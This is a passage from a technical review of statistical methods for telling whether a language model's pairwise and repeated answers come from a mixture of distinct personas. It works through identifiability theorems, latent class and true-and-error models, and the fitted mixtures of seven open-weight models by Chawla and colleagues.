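Zhang and colleagues describe another exception, in which two components have equal weight and all options except 1 and 2 have the same score. In one version, the first component chooses either option 1 or option 2 over any other option 90% of the time, and the second does so 10% of the time. Neither has a preference between options 1 and 2. In the other version, the first component chooses option 1 over any other option except 2 90% of the time, but chooses option 2 over those same options only 10% of the time. These rates are reversed for the second component, so each has a preference of almost 99% between options 1 and 2. In both versions, every pair of options splits 50/50 overall, as it would for a single persona with no preferences.

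Zhang and colleagues think researchers can reasonably ignore such special cases in practice. That seems fair for exact ties and perfect symmetry, but identifying a mixture close to one of these cases may still take an enormous amount of data.

### More components and larger menus

The 2022 theorem covers only two components. A mixture of H components over n options has Hn − 1 unknowns, so identifying three components from pairwise choices takes at least seven options, and identifying five takes at least eleven. Nobody has shown in general that pairwise choices are enough even then, and Fang and colleagues write that many questions about such mixtures remain open.

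Dhawan, Mao and Pananjady (2023), in *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences*, give a counterexample with three equally common components. Only the scores of two options, X and Y, vary between components:

| Component | First mixture: X, Y | Second mixture: X, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

In both mixtures, X has scores of 1, 2 and 3, Y has scores of 2, 3 and 4, and Y leads X by 0, 1 and 2 points. The mixtures differ in which score for X goes with which score for Y. The example was devised for comparisons that return the score difference itself, but it also works for Bradley–Terry choices, whose probabilities depend only on those differences. Adding more options does not help if all three components agree about them. Such exact agreement is an exception of measure zero, so the example rules out strict identifiability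 but leaves open whether the mixture is generically identifiable.

In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a small language model trained on pairwise choices did no better than chance at sorting new choices into three or four underlying groups. Longer rankings made the groups recoverable. This is only indirect evidence about identifiability, because working out which group produced a single choice is harder than estimating each group's scores from all the choices together.

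Researchers can learn more from single-question conversations by offering more than two options. Zhao and Xia proved that choices from sets of two, three and four options strictly identify a mixture of two Plackett–Luce components. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to larger sets by making an option's chance of being chosen proportional to e raised to its score. The extra information comes from removing an option:

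P(X first, Y second) = P(Y chosen without X) − P(Y chosen with X)

If Y's share rises from 20% to 45% when X is removed from the menu, then 25% of conversations rank X first and Y second. This recovers part of the joint distribution even though each conversation contains only one question.

The calculation assumes that removing X leaves the ranking of the other options unchanged. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio tests suggest that language models often violate this assumption, since adding a third portfolio worse than the first two changed the odds between those two. The method also cannot distinguish the two mixtures in the example with options A to D, because both give the same first choice from every possible menu. That does not contradict the theorem, which excludes components that never err.

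Recording a complete ranking in each conversation would help further. But Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that even complete rankings do not strictly identify k components when there are 2k − 1 or fewer options. They point to a published analysis of an Irish election that found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates. A different set of blocs might fit those votes equally well.

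### When a component is not Bradley–Terry

These positive results depend on the assumption about how each component chooses. If a persona chooses differently, a fitted mixture may include extra components that match no persona.

A tremble shows this exactly. Suppose a single persona follows the Bradley–Terry model but picks blindly with probability α:

P(i over j) = α × ½ + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

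A Bradley–Terry component with equal scores for all options chooses each option in a pair half the time. The formula therefore also describes a two-component mixture with weights α and 1 − α. A researcher who fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry mixture would find a second "persona" with no preferences, but its choices would be the first persona's lapses. Sometimes picking whichever option comes first has the same effect when the researcher pools answers from both orders.

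Chawla and colleagues guard against this by giving each component its own coin-flip term. They added it because language models often refuse to choose in difficult cases or say that they are picking at random.

Other kinds of misfit are harder to remove. The earlier chooser, with one utility and a very uncertain opinion of option Z, produced shares of 99%, 51% and 59%, which a mixture of Bradley–Terry models can match but a single one cannot. A component with very large gaps between its scores behaves almost like an error-free ranking, so a mixture with enough components can approximate any pairwise shares that a distribution over rankings can produce. Those include the shares from a single persona whose noise doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry form, as long as the noise amounts to one random error per option. If extra components improve the fit, one Bradley–Terry model is inadequate, but there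 may still be only one persona.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their data cannot separate several components from noise that is correlated across comparisons unless the statistical model describes those correlations explicitly. They found several components even for some factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger, and attribute these to persistent confusion about particular items rather than to different values.

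Researchers can test the Bradley–Terry assumption for a single component because it implies strong stochastic transitivity. Testing it inside a mixture is harder because nobody observes which component made each choice. With two components and five options, there are ten equations and nine unknowns, which leaves one equation for checking the assumption. With fifty options, there are 1,126 equations left for checking it. But when a two-component model fails such a check, the natural response is to add a third component, which can only improve the fit to the same data, whether or not a third persona exists.

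Simulations don't necessarily expose the problem either. Chawla and colleagues, who describe their mixture model as "liable to be unidentifiable", generated artificial choices from the model itself and tried to recover the components. Recovery worked well with up to four components and less well with five. This is good evidence that the fitting procedure works when its assumptions hold. A test for false components would need artificial choices from a single persona, with a different kind of noise from the one the model assumes.

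### Identifiability and limited data

Even when a mixture is identifiable, identifying it may require more data than anyone can collect. If each persona in the four-option example makes occasional Bradley–Terry errors, with a gap of 5 between neighbouring scores, it chooses the better of two neighbouring options 99.3% of the time. In the first mixture, D then beats A about once in 300 conversations, and C beats A about once in 22,000. In the second mixture, these two rates are swapped.

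The two mixtures differ only in these rare upsets and the matching ones for B. With 100 runs per pair, a researcher would probably see no upsets between A and either rival. A few thousand runs would be enough to distinguish the mixtures if the Bradley–Terry assumption held exactly, but a tremble that affected one pair slightly more than another could easily hide the difference. Upsets are even rarer when the personas are more consistent. With a gap of 10 between neighbours, the more common upset happens only once in about 44,000 conversations.

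Expectation–maximisation, the standard algorithm for fitting a mixture, can miss the best fit. It alternates between estimating which component produced each answer and re-estimating the components' scores. Dhawan and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 50 options, 1,000 comparisons and two components with opposite scores. It was reliable when it started reasonably close to the true scores, but it often failed from random starting points. They found better starting points using the squared differences between options' scores. This requires data on the size of each difference, which can't be read from a choice that only shows which of two options was preferred.

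## What several answers from one conversation add

When a conversation contains two questions, a researcher can record the answers as a pair, which no number of single-question conversations can provide. Suppose the researcher asks about the colleague who pads expense claims and then about one who cheats on tax, with A for reporting and B for keeping quiet both times. In each of the three cases from the start, let every persona have the same chance of A on both questions, and let chance settle its two answers separately. Each question alone still splits 70/30, but the pairs differ:

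| Case | AA | AB | BA | BB | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one persona, chance 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2: two error-free personas | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 3: two personas, chances 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

In case 3, for example, the share of AA is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.53. The covariance is the share of AA minus the 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 that unrelated answers would produce. If persona k has a weight of πₖ and chances aₖ and bₖ of answering A to the two questions, then

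Covariance = Σₖ πₖ (aₖ − 0.7)(bₖ − 0.7)

If each persona treats both questions alike, the covariance between the two answers equals the variance due to persona, which can't be estimated from one answer per conversation. Twenty conversations would be plenty to tell case 1 from case 2. Case 3 is harder to detect because its correlation is only 0.04 / 0.21 ≈ 0.19. Detecting that correlation with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 220 conversations.

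A covariance of zero does not rule out several personas. Four error-free personas, one for each pair of answers, with weights of 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, reproduce the table for case 1 exactly. One persona per pattern of answers is enough for any number of questions, but twenty questions could require over a million personas. If the answers are all unrelated, knowing how such a persona answered nineteen questions wouldn't help predict the twentieth, so it is hardly a persona in the sense used here.

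### Latent classes and local independence

Social scientists analyse data of this kind with latent class models, in which each respondent belongs to one unobserved class. Here each conversation is a respondent. In the notation of Xu, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Latent Class Analysis for Dichotomous Responses*, lightly adapted, class k has a weight πₖ and a probability βⱼₖ of answering A to question j. With yⱼ = 1 for A and 0 for B, the probability of a whole pattern of answers to J questions is

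P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ βⱼₖ^yⱼ (1 − βⱼₖ)^(1 − yⱼ)

The product over questions assumes local independence, meaning that answers are independent of each other once the class is known. All dependence between answers must then come from differences between classes. A latent class model allows each class any probability of answering A on each question, without the scores or ranking that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models requires.

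Two questions are enough to show that answers are related, but not to determine the classes. A two-class model has five unknowns (one weight and four probabilities), while a table of answer pairs has only three free proportions. The table for case 3 also fits a mixture in which 80% of conversations express a persona with a 0.8 chance of A, and 20% express one with a 0.3 chance. The share of AA is again 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.53, and the other three shares match too. So a researcher could not tell from this table whether the more lenient persona appears in half of all conversations or a fifth.

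### Three questions and two classes

A third question is usually enough to identify the two personas. Suppose a researcher divides the conversations by the answer given to it. The stricter persona will be more common in the group with answer A, and the more lenient one in the group with answer B. Each group has its own table of answers to the first two questions, and both tables mix the same two personas in different proportions. Apart from special cases, only one pair of personas can produce both tables.

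The psychometrician Joseph Kruskal proved the general result in the 1970s, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, extended it to many questions. For each of three questions, write a matrix with one row per class, listing that class's probability of each answer. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. With r classes, the joint distribution determines all the weights and probabilities, apart from the order of the classes, if

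I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

With two classes and two possible answers, a question has rank 2 if the classes answer it differently and rank 1 if they answer it alike. The condition then requires the three ranks to add up to 6, so all three questions must separate the classes.

To handle more classes, Allman and colleagues bundle questions together. Five binary questions can form two pairs and a single question, which behave like three questions with four, four and two possible answers. For four classes, the ranks are generically 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which is just enough. In general, p binary questions generically identify r classes if

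p ≥ 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Two classes need three questions, four need five and eight need seven. Many positive results about mixtures of rankings also depend on having several answers from the same source. Zhang and colleagues point out that one common method of proof needs at least three comparisons from the same component, which a complete ranking of four options supplies.

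Counting parameters gives a quick check on how many classes are possible. J binary questions have 2^J patterns of answers, whose shares add up to 1, so 2^J − 1 of the shares are free. A model with r classes has r − 1 free weights and rJ probabilities.

| Binary questions | Free proportions | Most classes the count allows | Most classes the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
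| 4 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 127 | 16 | 8 |

With five questions, a six-class model would have 35 unknowns and only 31 proportions to determine them. Song and Hong (2026) excluded a six-class model for this reason in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, which used a million AI-written descriptions of imaginary Koreans, coded for mentions of five kinds of digital media.

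Having at least as many proportions as unknowns is necessary to determine the unknowns, but it is not sufficient. Three classes and four questions give 14 unknowns and 15 proportions, yet Allman and colleagues cite the statistician Leo Goodman's finding that the possible distributions form a space of only 13 dimensions. Infinitely many sets of values for the unknowns therefore fit equally well.

These theorems assume unlimited data and a known number of classes. With three questions, the two mixtures that produced the same table of pairs differ by only 1.2 percentage points in the share of each of the eight answer patterns. The share of AAA, for example, is 42.7% in one and 41.5% in the other. Telling the two mixtures apart with 80% probability would take roughly 600 conversations.

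### Separate characters or a sliding scale

Conversations might also differ by degrees. Instead of a strict persona and a lenient one, there could be a whole range of strictness. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, treat both possibilities as versions of one model:

P(A on question j, given z) = f(βⱼ + αⱼz)

Here z is the hidden trait, f is an increasing function, βⱼ sets how often A is chosen overall, and αⱼ sets how strongly the trait affects question j. The model is a latent class model if z has only a few possible values, and resembles the models examiners use to measure ability if z varies smoothly.

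A few questions can't distinguish a few distinct classes of conversation from a smooth curve. If both questions have the same chance of A within any conversation, the table of answer pairs depends only on the mean and standard deviation of that chance across conversations. Any spread with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gives the table for case 3, whether it consists of two points or a smooth curve. With five such questions, the joint distribution of answers depends only on the first five moments of the spread, and three well-chosen classes can match those moments for any smooth curve.

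Cui and Xu prove that, if the distribution of z is smooth but otherwise unrestricted, exact identifiability fails for almost every set of question parameters. A small change to the parameters can always be offset by a change in the distribution of z. But they show that this ambiguity shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of questions, and that estimates can approach the truth as both questions and conversations increase. The bound contains unspecified constants, so it doesn't give the number of questions needed in practice.

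The pattern of the fitted classes can help distinguish separate characters from a continuous scale. Song and Hong decided in advance to add a class only if it showed a new combination of activities, not if it merely mentioned all of them more or less often. By the same reasoning, three classes that are lenient, moderate and strict on every question are probably ranges on one continuous scale. Two classes would be better evidence of separate characters if one reported colleagues for tax fraud but excused plagiarism and the other did the reverse. Such a scale would still mean that conversations differ in character, but the number of classes would be an artefact of the analysis.

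Local independence can also fail, which creates classes that match no persona. Anything that affects the answer to a question about padded expenses, such as a chance misreading of "padded", is likely to affect the answer to a question about padded mileage claims. Zhao and Xia note that comparisons by the same respondent are not independent if the respondent follows a ranking. For example, a single persona with no preferences that ranked X, Y and Z at random in each conversation would always choose X over Z after choosing X over Y and Y over Z. A latent class model would need several classes to reproduce this. Song and Hong checked local independence by comparing the observed table for each pair of items with the one their model predicted. A researcher can also reduce the risk by choosing questions with little in common except the kind of character that would answer them in a certain way.

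### Asking the same question twice

Psychologists have a more direct way to measure error, which is to repeat a question. In the true-and-error model, as Birnbaum (2011) describes it in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, a person has fixed true preferences throughout a block of questions, and random errors disturb the answers. True preferences may differ between people, or between blocks for the same person. Let p be the probability of truly preferring A, and let e, which is below ½, be the probability of an error. If the same question appears twice in a block, with other questions in between, then

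P(AA) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(one A and one B) = 2e(1 − e)

The rate of reversals depends only on e. Once a researcher knows e, the overall share of A gives p. If the earlier table showed two answers to one repeated question, the estimates would be:

| Case | Reversals | Error rate e | True preference for A, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.22 | 0.85 |

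The model is correct for cases 1 and 2 but wrong for case 3. Because it assumes the same error rate for both preferences, it estimates that 15% of conversations truly favour B, although neither persona does. With two answers per conversation, the only way to test the model is to check whether AB and BA are equally common, and in case 3 they are. Asking the question three times would remove the need to assume equal error rates, since three answers can identify any two classes that differ.

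Birnbaum tested the true-and-error model on 327 people, who chose between the two gambles in each of ten pairs, twice per pair. On one pair, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times and 71 switched. The safer gamble received 66% of the choices, so about 146 people would have switched if their answers had been independent. The model fitted well, with p = 0.72 and e = 0.12. On all ten pairs, the data were clearly inconsistent with independence but consistent with the model. These results show that different people have different stable preferences, much as different conversations would under a persona mixture.

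### The dispute over independence

Birnbaum criticised work by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, who had modelled each person as drawing a new ranking for every choice. They put unrelated questions between the important ones to make the answers independent, then analysed only the marginal shares for each pair of options.

Birnbaum objected that marginals can hide how a person is choosing. In one of his examples, a person follows the ranking X, Y, Z in 33 blocks, Z, X, Y in 33 and Y, Z, X in 34. In another, a person always chooses in a cycle, preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X in 66 blocks and the reverse in 34. Both people choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X about two-thirds of the time, although only the first ever follows a ranking. We can tell them apart only by looking at the combinations of answers within each block.

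He also questioned whether the unrelated questions had made the answers independent. For 15 of the 18 participants in the earlier study, answers agreed less between blocks far apart in time than between blocks close together, which suggests that their preferences had drifted. In his own work with Bahra, a few people reversed their answers to all twenty problems from one block to another.

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered that Birnbaum's tests for independence had unknown false-positive rates and that his findings did not hold up in the rest of the same participants' data. They also pointed out that the statistical test assumes independent choices, but a mixture of rankings does not require them. They argued that the standard true-and-error model implies independence too. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, replied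 that this is true only when there is a single true preference. For example, if the probability of truly preferring an option is p = 0.63 and the error rate is e = 0.11, that option has a 60% share and is chosen both times in 50% of blocks, compared with 36% if answers were independent.

Birnbaum's argument for examining combinations holds whichever side is right about those participants. Researchers can't be sure that one of a person's answers doesn't influence the next, but they can guarantee that a language model's answers are independent by asking each question in a separate conversation. They can then see what changes when the same questions share one conversation. The two sides' assumptions also match the earlier contrast between drawing a new ranking for each choice and keeping one ranking for a whole conversation.

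### When an earlier answer affects a later one

The true-and-error model assumes that repeated answers agree because the same preference produced both. But a language model's first answer is still in its context when it gives the second, so it can copy the first. If it always does, there are no reversals and the estimated error rate is zero. A single persona that answers A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise, then repeats its first answer, gives AA 70% of the time and BB 30%, the same as in case 2.

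Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, showed how strong this effect can be. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a city, and then asked for a final answer. When the first answer remained visible and the model received no advice, it never changed its answer. When "xx" replaced the first answer, the model changed it about one time in eight, judging by the reported averages. A researcher who applied true-and-error analysis to the answers given with the first one visible would conclude that the model had a firm opinion in every conversation, even when it had been guessing.

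They argue that the model was not copying blindly. In a test that asked which of two numbers was even, they replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 75% of the time, but changed its own correct answers only 9% of the time. A question about loyalty or honesty may have no obviously wrong answer to correct, so an earlier answer could have more influence there.

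Seeing its earlier answers can also make a model's answers more varied. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same questions 30 times, either in separate conversations or in one. On four-option questions that called for a random choice, the most common answer's average share fell from 77% in separate conversations to 29% in a shared one. On opinion questions, it fell only from 89% to 68%. Vo and colleagues interpret a persistent answer as a sign of a genuine preference, but a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text would produce the same pattern.

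Economists have a general name for the difficulty. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, asked why people who have experienced something once, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. Under heterogeneity, they differed from other people all along. Under state dependence, the first experience changed them. He illustrated the possibilities with urns of red and black balls:

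| What happens to the urns | Equivalent in a language model |
|---|---|
| All urns are identical and every ball goes back | One persona with random answers |
| Urns differ and every ball goes back | A persona mixture |
| Urns start out identical, and drawing a red ball adds more red balls | Earlier answers influence later ones |
| Urns start out identical, and their contents change at random, whatever the draws | A persona that drifts during a conversation |

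The second scheme can be impossible to tell apart from a variant of the third in which drawing either colour adds more of it. Suppose every urn starts with seven red balls and three black, and each ball drawn goes back with one more of the same colour. The chance of drawing two reds is 0.7 × 8/11 = 0.51. A well-known result in probability shows that every possible sequence of draws is exactly as likely as it would be if each urn's contents never changed but the share of red varied from urn to urn according to a particular beta distribution, so no amount of data on the draws can distinguish the two explanations.

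Heckman could only observe people's histories, but a researcher can edit a language model's conversation history. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) takes finished conversations, changes the model's side of them and replays the same user messages. If the later answers change, the earlier ones must have influenced them. Earlier answers can also influence answers to different questions. In *AMEL* (2026), a series of mostly negative or mostly positive answers shifted models' judgements of new items in the same direction, and five such answers had as much effect as fifty.

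Heckman's distinction also applies differently to a language model. If the prompt is fixed and each answer is a single letter, all conversations are identical until the model produces its first letter. That letter is the only thing that can make the next answer depend on the first, so in Heckman's terms all the dependence is state dependence. The more useful question is whether the model repeats the letter (or the wording attached to it) or treats the answer as evidence about which character is speaking.

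Swapping the labels between questions can expose a model that simply copies letters, but it doesn't prevent the model from copying the content of an answer. Birnbaum used a similar precaution with people, who had to press opposite buttons to give the same answer twice. A stronger test would insert an answer about padded expenses and then ask a question with unrelated wording and subject matter. Knowledge of the character would help the model answer that question, but copying would not.

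## Mixture models fitted to language model choices

Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of rankings to the choices of seven language models and concluded that such models "may not in fact be singular but plural". Each conversation in their data contains a single choice, so the data consist only of marginals.

### Seven models, four tasks

The seven models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and have between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, and the models chose between all 1,225 pairs. In the first three tasks, they picked the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. In the fourth, taken from the Moral Machine study, they decided which of two pedestrians a driverless car should sacrifice.

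Chawla and colleagues used four prompt wordings, each with both orders of the items. Two of the wordings began with a role-play line, such as "You are a professional comedian with refined taste in humor". Some of the models reason in writing before they answer, but the researchers recorded only the final choice.

### Testing for a single ordering

Before fitting any mixture, they tested whether one score per item plus i.i.d. noise could explain the choices. Such noise always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. They sorted the items by Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against all the others, and measured how far each triple i, j, k in that order fell short of the condition:

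Shortfall = max( max(P(i over j), P(j over k)) − P(i over k), 0 )

If i beats j 60% of the time, j beats k 80% and i beats k only 70%, the shortfall is 0.1.

Sampling error produces some shortfalls even when the condition holds exactly. To see how many to expect, Chawla and colleagues fitted a rising curve that predicts each win rate from the gap between two Borda counts and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real choices nearly always had larger shortfalls than the simulated ones. When they repeated the test for each prompt and order separately, the typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

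The simulation only approximates "any i.i.d. noise", because its derivation assumes that the scores lie fairly close together. For example, if a Bradley–Terry chooser has 40 items with nearly equal scores and ten whose scores are far apart, a Borda gap of 0.02 could mean a 99% win rate between two of the ten but only 53% between two of the 40. The curve would give both pairs the same rate. This error could make the simulated shortfalls too large or too small, so the smallest excesses are less reliable than the large ones.

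### The mixture model

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture in which component k has a weight πₖ, a score uᵢₖ for each item and a probability αₖ of choosing blindly:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(uᵢₖ − uⱼₖ)) ]

The mixtures could have up to five components. With 50 items, a five-component mixture has 249 unknown scores and weights plus five blind-choice rates, to be estimated from 1,225 win rates.

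Their analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns before seeing any data. They used a Dirichlet process prior for the weights, which lets the data influence how many components get substantial weight. This prior divides the total weight like a stick of length 1 being broken into pieces. The first component gets a piece of random size, the second gets a random part of what remains, and so on, with the fifth getting whatever is left. A parameter γ controls the sizes, and the first piece averages 1/(1 + γ) of the stick.

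Chawla and colleagues ran simulations with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which give the first component an average share of 91% and 67%, respectively. Without the limit of five components, the expected number used at least once in m comparisons is about γ ln(1 + m/γ). For 100,000 comparisons, this is 1.4 components when γ is 0.1 and 6.1 when it is 0.5.

### Effective component counts

A component with a weight of 1% shouldn't count as much as one with 50%. Chawla and colleagues therefore report an effective component count:

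k_eff = e^(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ)

The effective number of components is 1 if a single component has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and 1.06 if the weights are 99% and 1%. The paper also reports a mixture fitted to human answers to the moral dilemmas, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. These weights give e^(0.311 + 0.350 + 0.285) = e^0.946 ≈ 2.58 effective components. The paper's figure is 2.57 because it is an average over many plausible sets of weights rather than a calculation from the rounded ones.

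| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Average of the seven | 2.82 | 2.36 | 2.02 | 2.31 |
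| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |
| Gain in predicting unseen pairs | Large | Large | Small or none | Small or none |

Four of these fits failed the standard convergence checks: DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3 on jokes, Qwen 2.5 on moral dilemmas, and Qwen 3.6 on half-lives.

The human components make some sense as moral outlooks. The largest favors sparing children and pregnant women, and the next largest favors sparing doctors, executives and other people of high status. Gemma 4 31B has a single component that resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B has two components that are harder to interpret, one of which favors sparing pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

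Four of the seven models have higher counts on the moral dilemmas than the human data, which pool the answers of many people with different views. DeepSeek-R1 14B's count is nearly twice the human count, but it seems unlikely that the model contains nearly twice as many moral outlooks as a human population. The human data are sparser, though, which may have lowered the human count.

### Predicting unseen pairs

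Adding components to a mixture never worsens its fit to the same data, so Chawla and colleagues also tested its predictions. They divided the pairs at random into five groups, fitted the model to four groups and predicted win rates in the fifth. Each item still appeared in about 39 of its 49 pairs, which was enough to estimate its scores. They used the mean squared error of the predictions to compare the mixture with a single Bradley–Terry model, with and without blind choices.

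The mixture did as well as or better than both alternatives in most cases. This is good evidence that the choices contain structure that one score per item misses, and that the extra components weren't only fitting random error.

It is weaker evidence that the structure is a set of rankings. Chawla and colleagues write that the mixture is favoured "exactly where the data exhibit the structure it is designed to capture", and describe the jokes and cities results as close to a single component. Their own counts don't support this. On jokes, five of the seven models have several components. On cities, the average count is 2.31, and OLMo 3 7B has 4.86 effective components. That average is almost the same as on half-lives, yet extra components improved predictions a lot on half-lives and little or not at all on cities.

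### From components to personas

The fitted model draws a new component for every comparison. Its likelihood, which measures how well it explains the data, depends only on how many times each item beat each other item. The calculation doesn't link one choice to another, because the data never include two choices that must have come from the same persona. If a component ranks children above executives and doctors above criminals, that combination comes from the Bradley–Terry assumption and the pooled win rates, not from observing both preferences in one conversation.

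Chawla and colleagues describe a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives whose weighted aggregate produces each answer. This description doesn't require lasting personas either, because a single persona that weighed the same competing considerations every time and chose partly by chance would fit it.

Mixture models fitted to factual tasks also have multiple components, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to "structured confusion" rather than values. On city populations, two components of DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, rank Denver third, and the largest component ranks it 41st, when it is actually 19th. The same method produced the components on factual tasks and on moral dilemmas, and nothing in the fit distinguishes the two sets. The number of components doesn't distinguish them either, since it is about as high on factual tasks as on jokes.

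Such confusion could arise when a model switches between ways of comparing things. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compared models' choices between two entities with the numbers they gave for each. The models often chose wrongly even when their own numbers implied the right answer, which suggests that they relied on shortcuts. If a model sometimes ranks cities by fame and sometimes by recalled population, Denver's rank will vary even if the model's persona stays the same.

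Gemma 4 31B has a single component on moral dilemmas, and a single component of this kind always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Yet the model's choices violate that condition by 0.033 more than the simulations do. This excess is larger than that of GPT-OSS 20B, which has 3.86 components. OLMo 3 7B has one component on half-lives and an excess of 0.077. Across 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the median excess is 0.028 where the mixture has essentially one component and 0.034 where it has several. If mixing several rankings were the main cause of the violations, these medians should differ much more.

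A single component also doesn't always indicate a firm, consistent view. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives get confused in several ways, while those with no knowledge produce one uninformative ranking.

The prompts may also have created some of the components. Chawla and colleagues ran the transitivity test separately for each prompt, but they fitted the mixtures to win counts pooled over all four prompts, two of which included the role-play line. If a model judged jokes one way as a comedian and another way without that instruction, the pooled counts would look like two equally weighted components, even if the model never varied under either prompt. The component counts of 2.00 and 1.99 for GPT-OSS 20B on jokes and half-lives match two equal components, although other combinations of weights could give the same numbers. Fitting the existing data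 separately for each prompt would settle this.

### How far to trust the number of components

Chawla and colleagues report tests on artificial choices with one, two, three and five true components. With one component, the estimated scores matched the true ones almost perfectly. With five, the correlation was still 0.95, but the errors were larger, especially in the smaller components. Recovery failed when most choices were blind or when many components had similar scores.

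The model allows at most five components, and recovery is worst near that limit. The counts of 4.89 and 4.86 are close to it, so the fit might use even more components if the limit were higher. DeepSeek-R1's count on moral dilemmas has a narrow 95% interval, from 4.86 to 4.91, but this measures uncertainty only on the assumption that the mixture model is right.

Dirichlet process mixtures are unreliable for counting components. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that when the data come from a single normal distribution, the model's probability that there is one cluster goes to 0 instead of 1 as the amount of data grows. *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves that the failure extends to essentially all families of discrete data.

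This result probably doesn't explain the high counts. The extra clusters tend to be small, as *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) notes, and the effective count gives small components little weight. The limit of five also means that the theorem doesn't apply to the model. The same paper discusses putting a prior on γ as a remedy, but Chawla and colleagues kept γ fixed.

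A wrong assumption about how each component chooses is a more serious problem. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the assumed form of the components is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of components goes to 0 as the data grow, because the model keeps adding components to correct the misfit. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) calls such errors "frequent, perhaps even invariable, in practice". With only 1,225 win rates and at most five components, the count can't grow without limit here, but extra components can still compensate for a poor model of a single chooser.

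### Other explanations for cycles

Researchers who study paired comparisons usually attribute intransitive choices either to a mixture of transitive orders or to features of the match-up, according to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). In games, for example, one player's style may work well against some opponents and badly against others. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) fits a single table of match-up strengths to such data, without a mixture. In its best model of results from the video game *StarCraft II*, more than 70% of triples violate stochastic transitivity.

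*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes a similar approach to preferences, describing each option by several numbers instead of one score. In the simplest case, each option is a point on a circle, and a single rule determines every choice:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−sin(aᵢ − aⱼ))

Here aᵢ is the angle of option i. If three options are 120° apart, each beats the next about 70% of the time. These three win rates add up to about 211%, but a mixture of error-free rankings can't exceed 200%. The same limit applies to any number of Bradley–Terry components with blind choices, because each component produces the same pairwise choices as some distribution over rankings.

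Chawla and colleagues could therefore check their existing data for cycles whose three win rates add up to clearly more than 200%. If there are any, no mixture of the kind they propose can be the full explanation. Such cycles might also explain why Gemma 4 31B violates transitivity without gaining extra components, but so could unequal noise across items.

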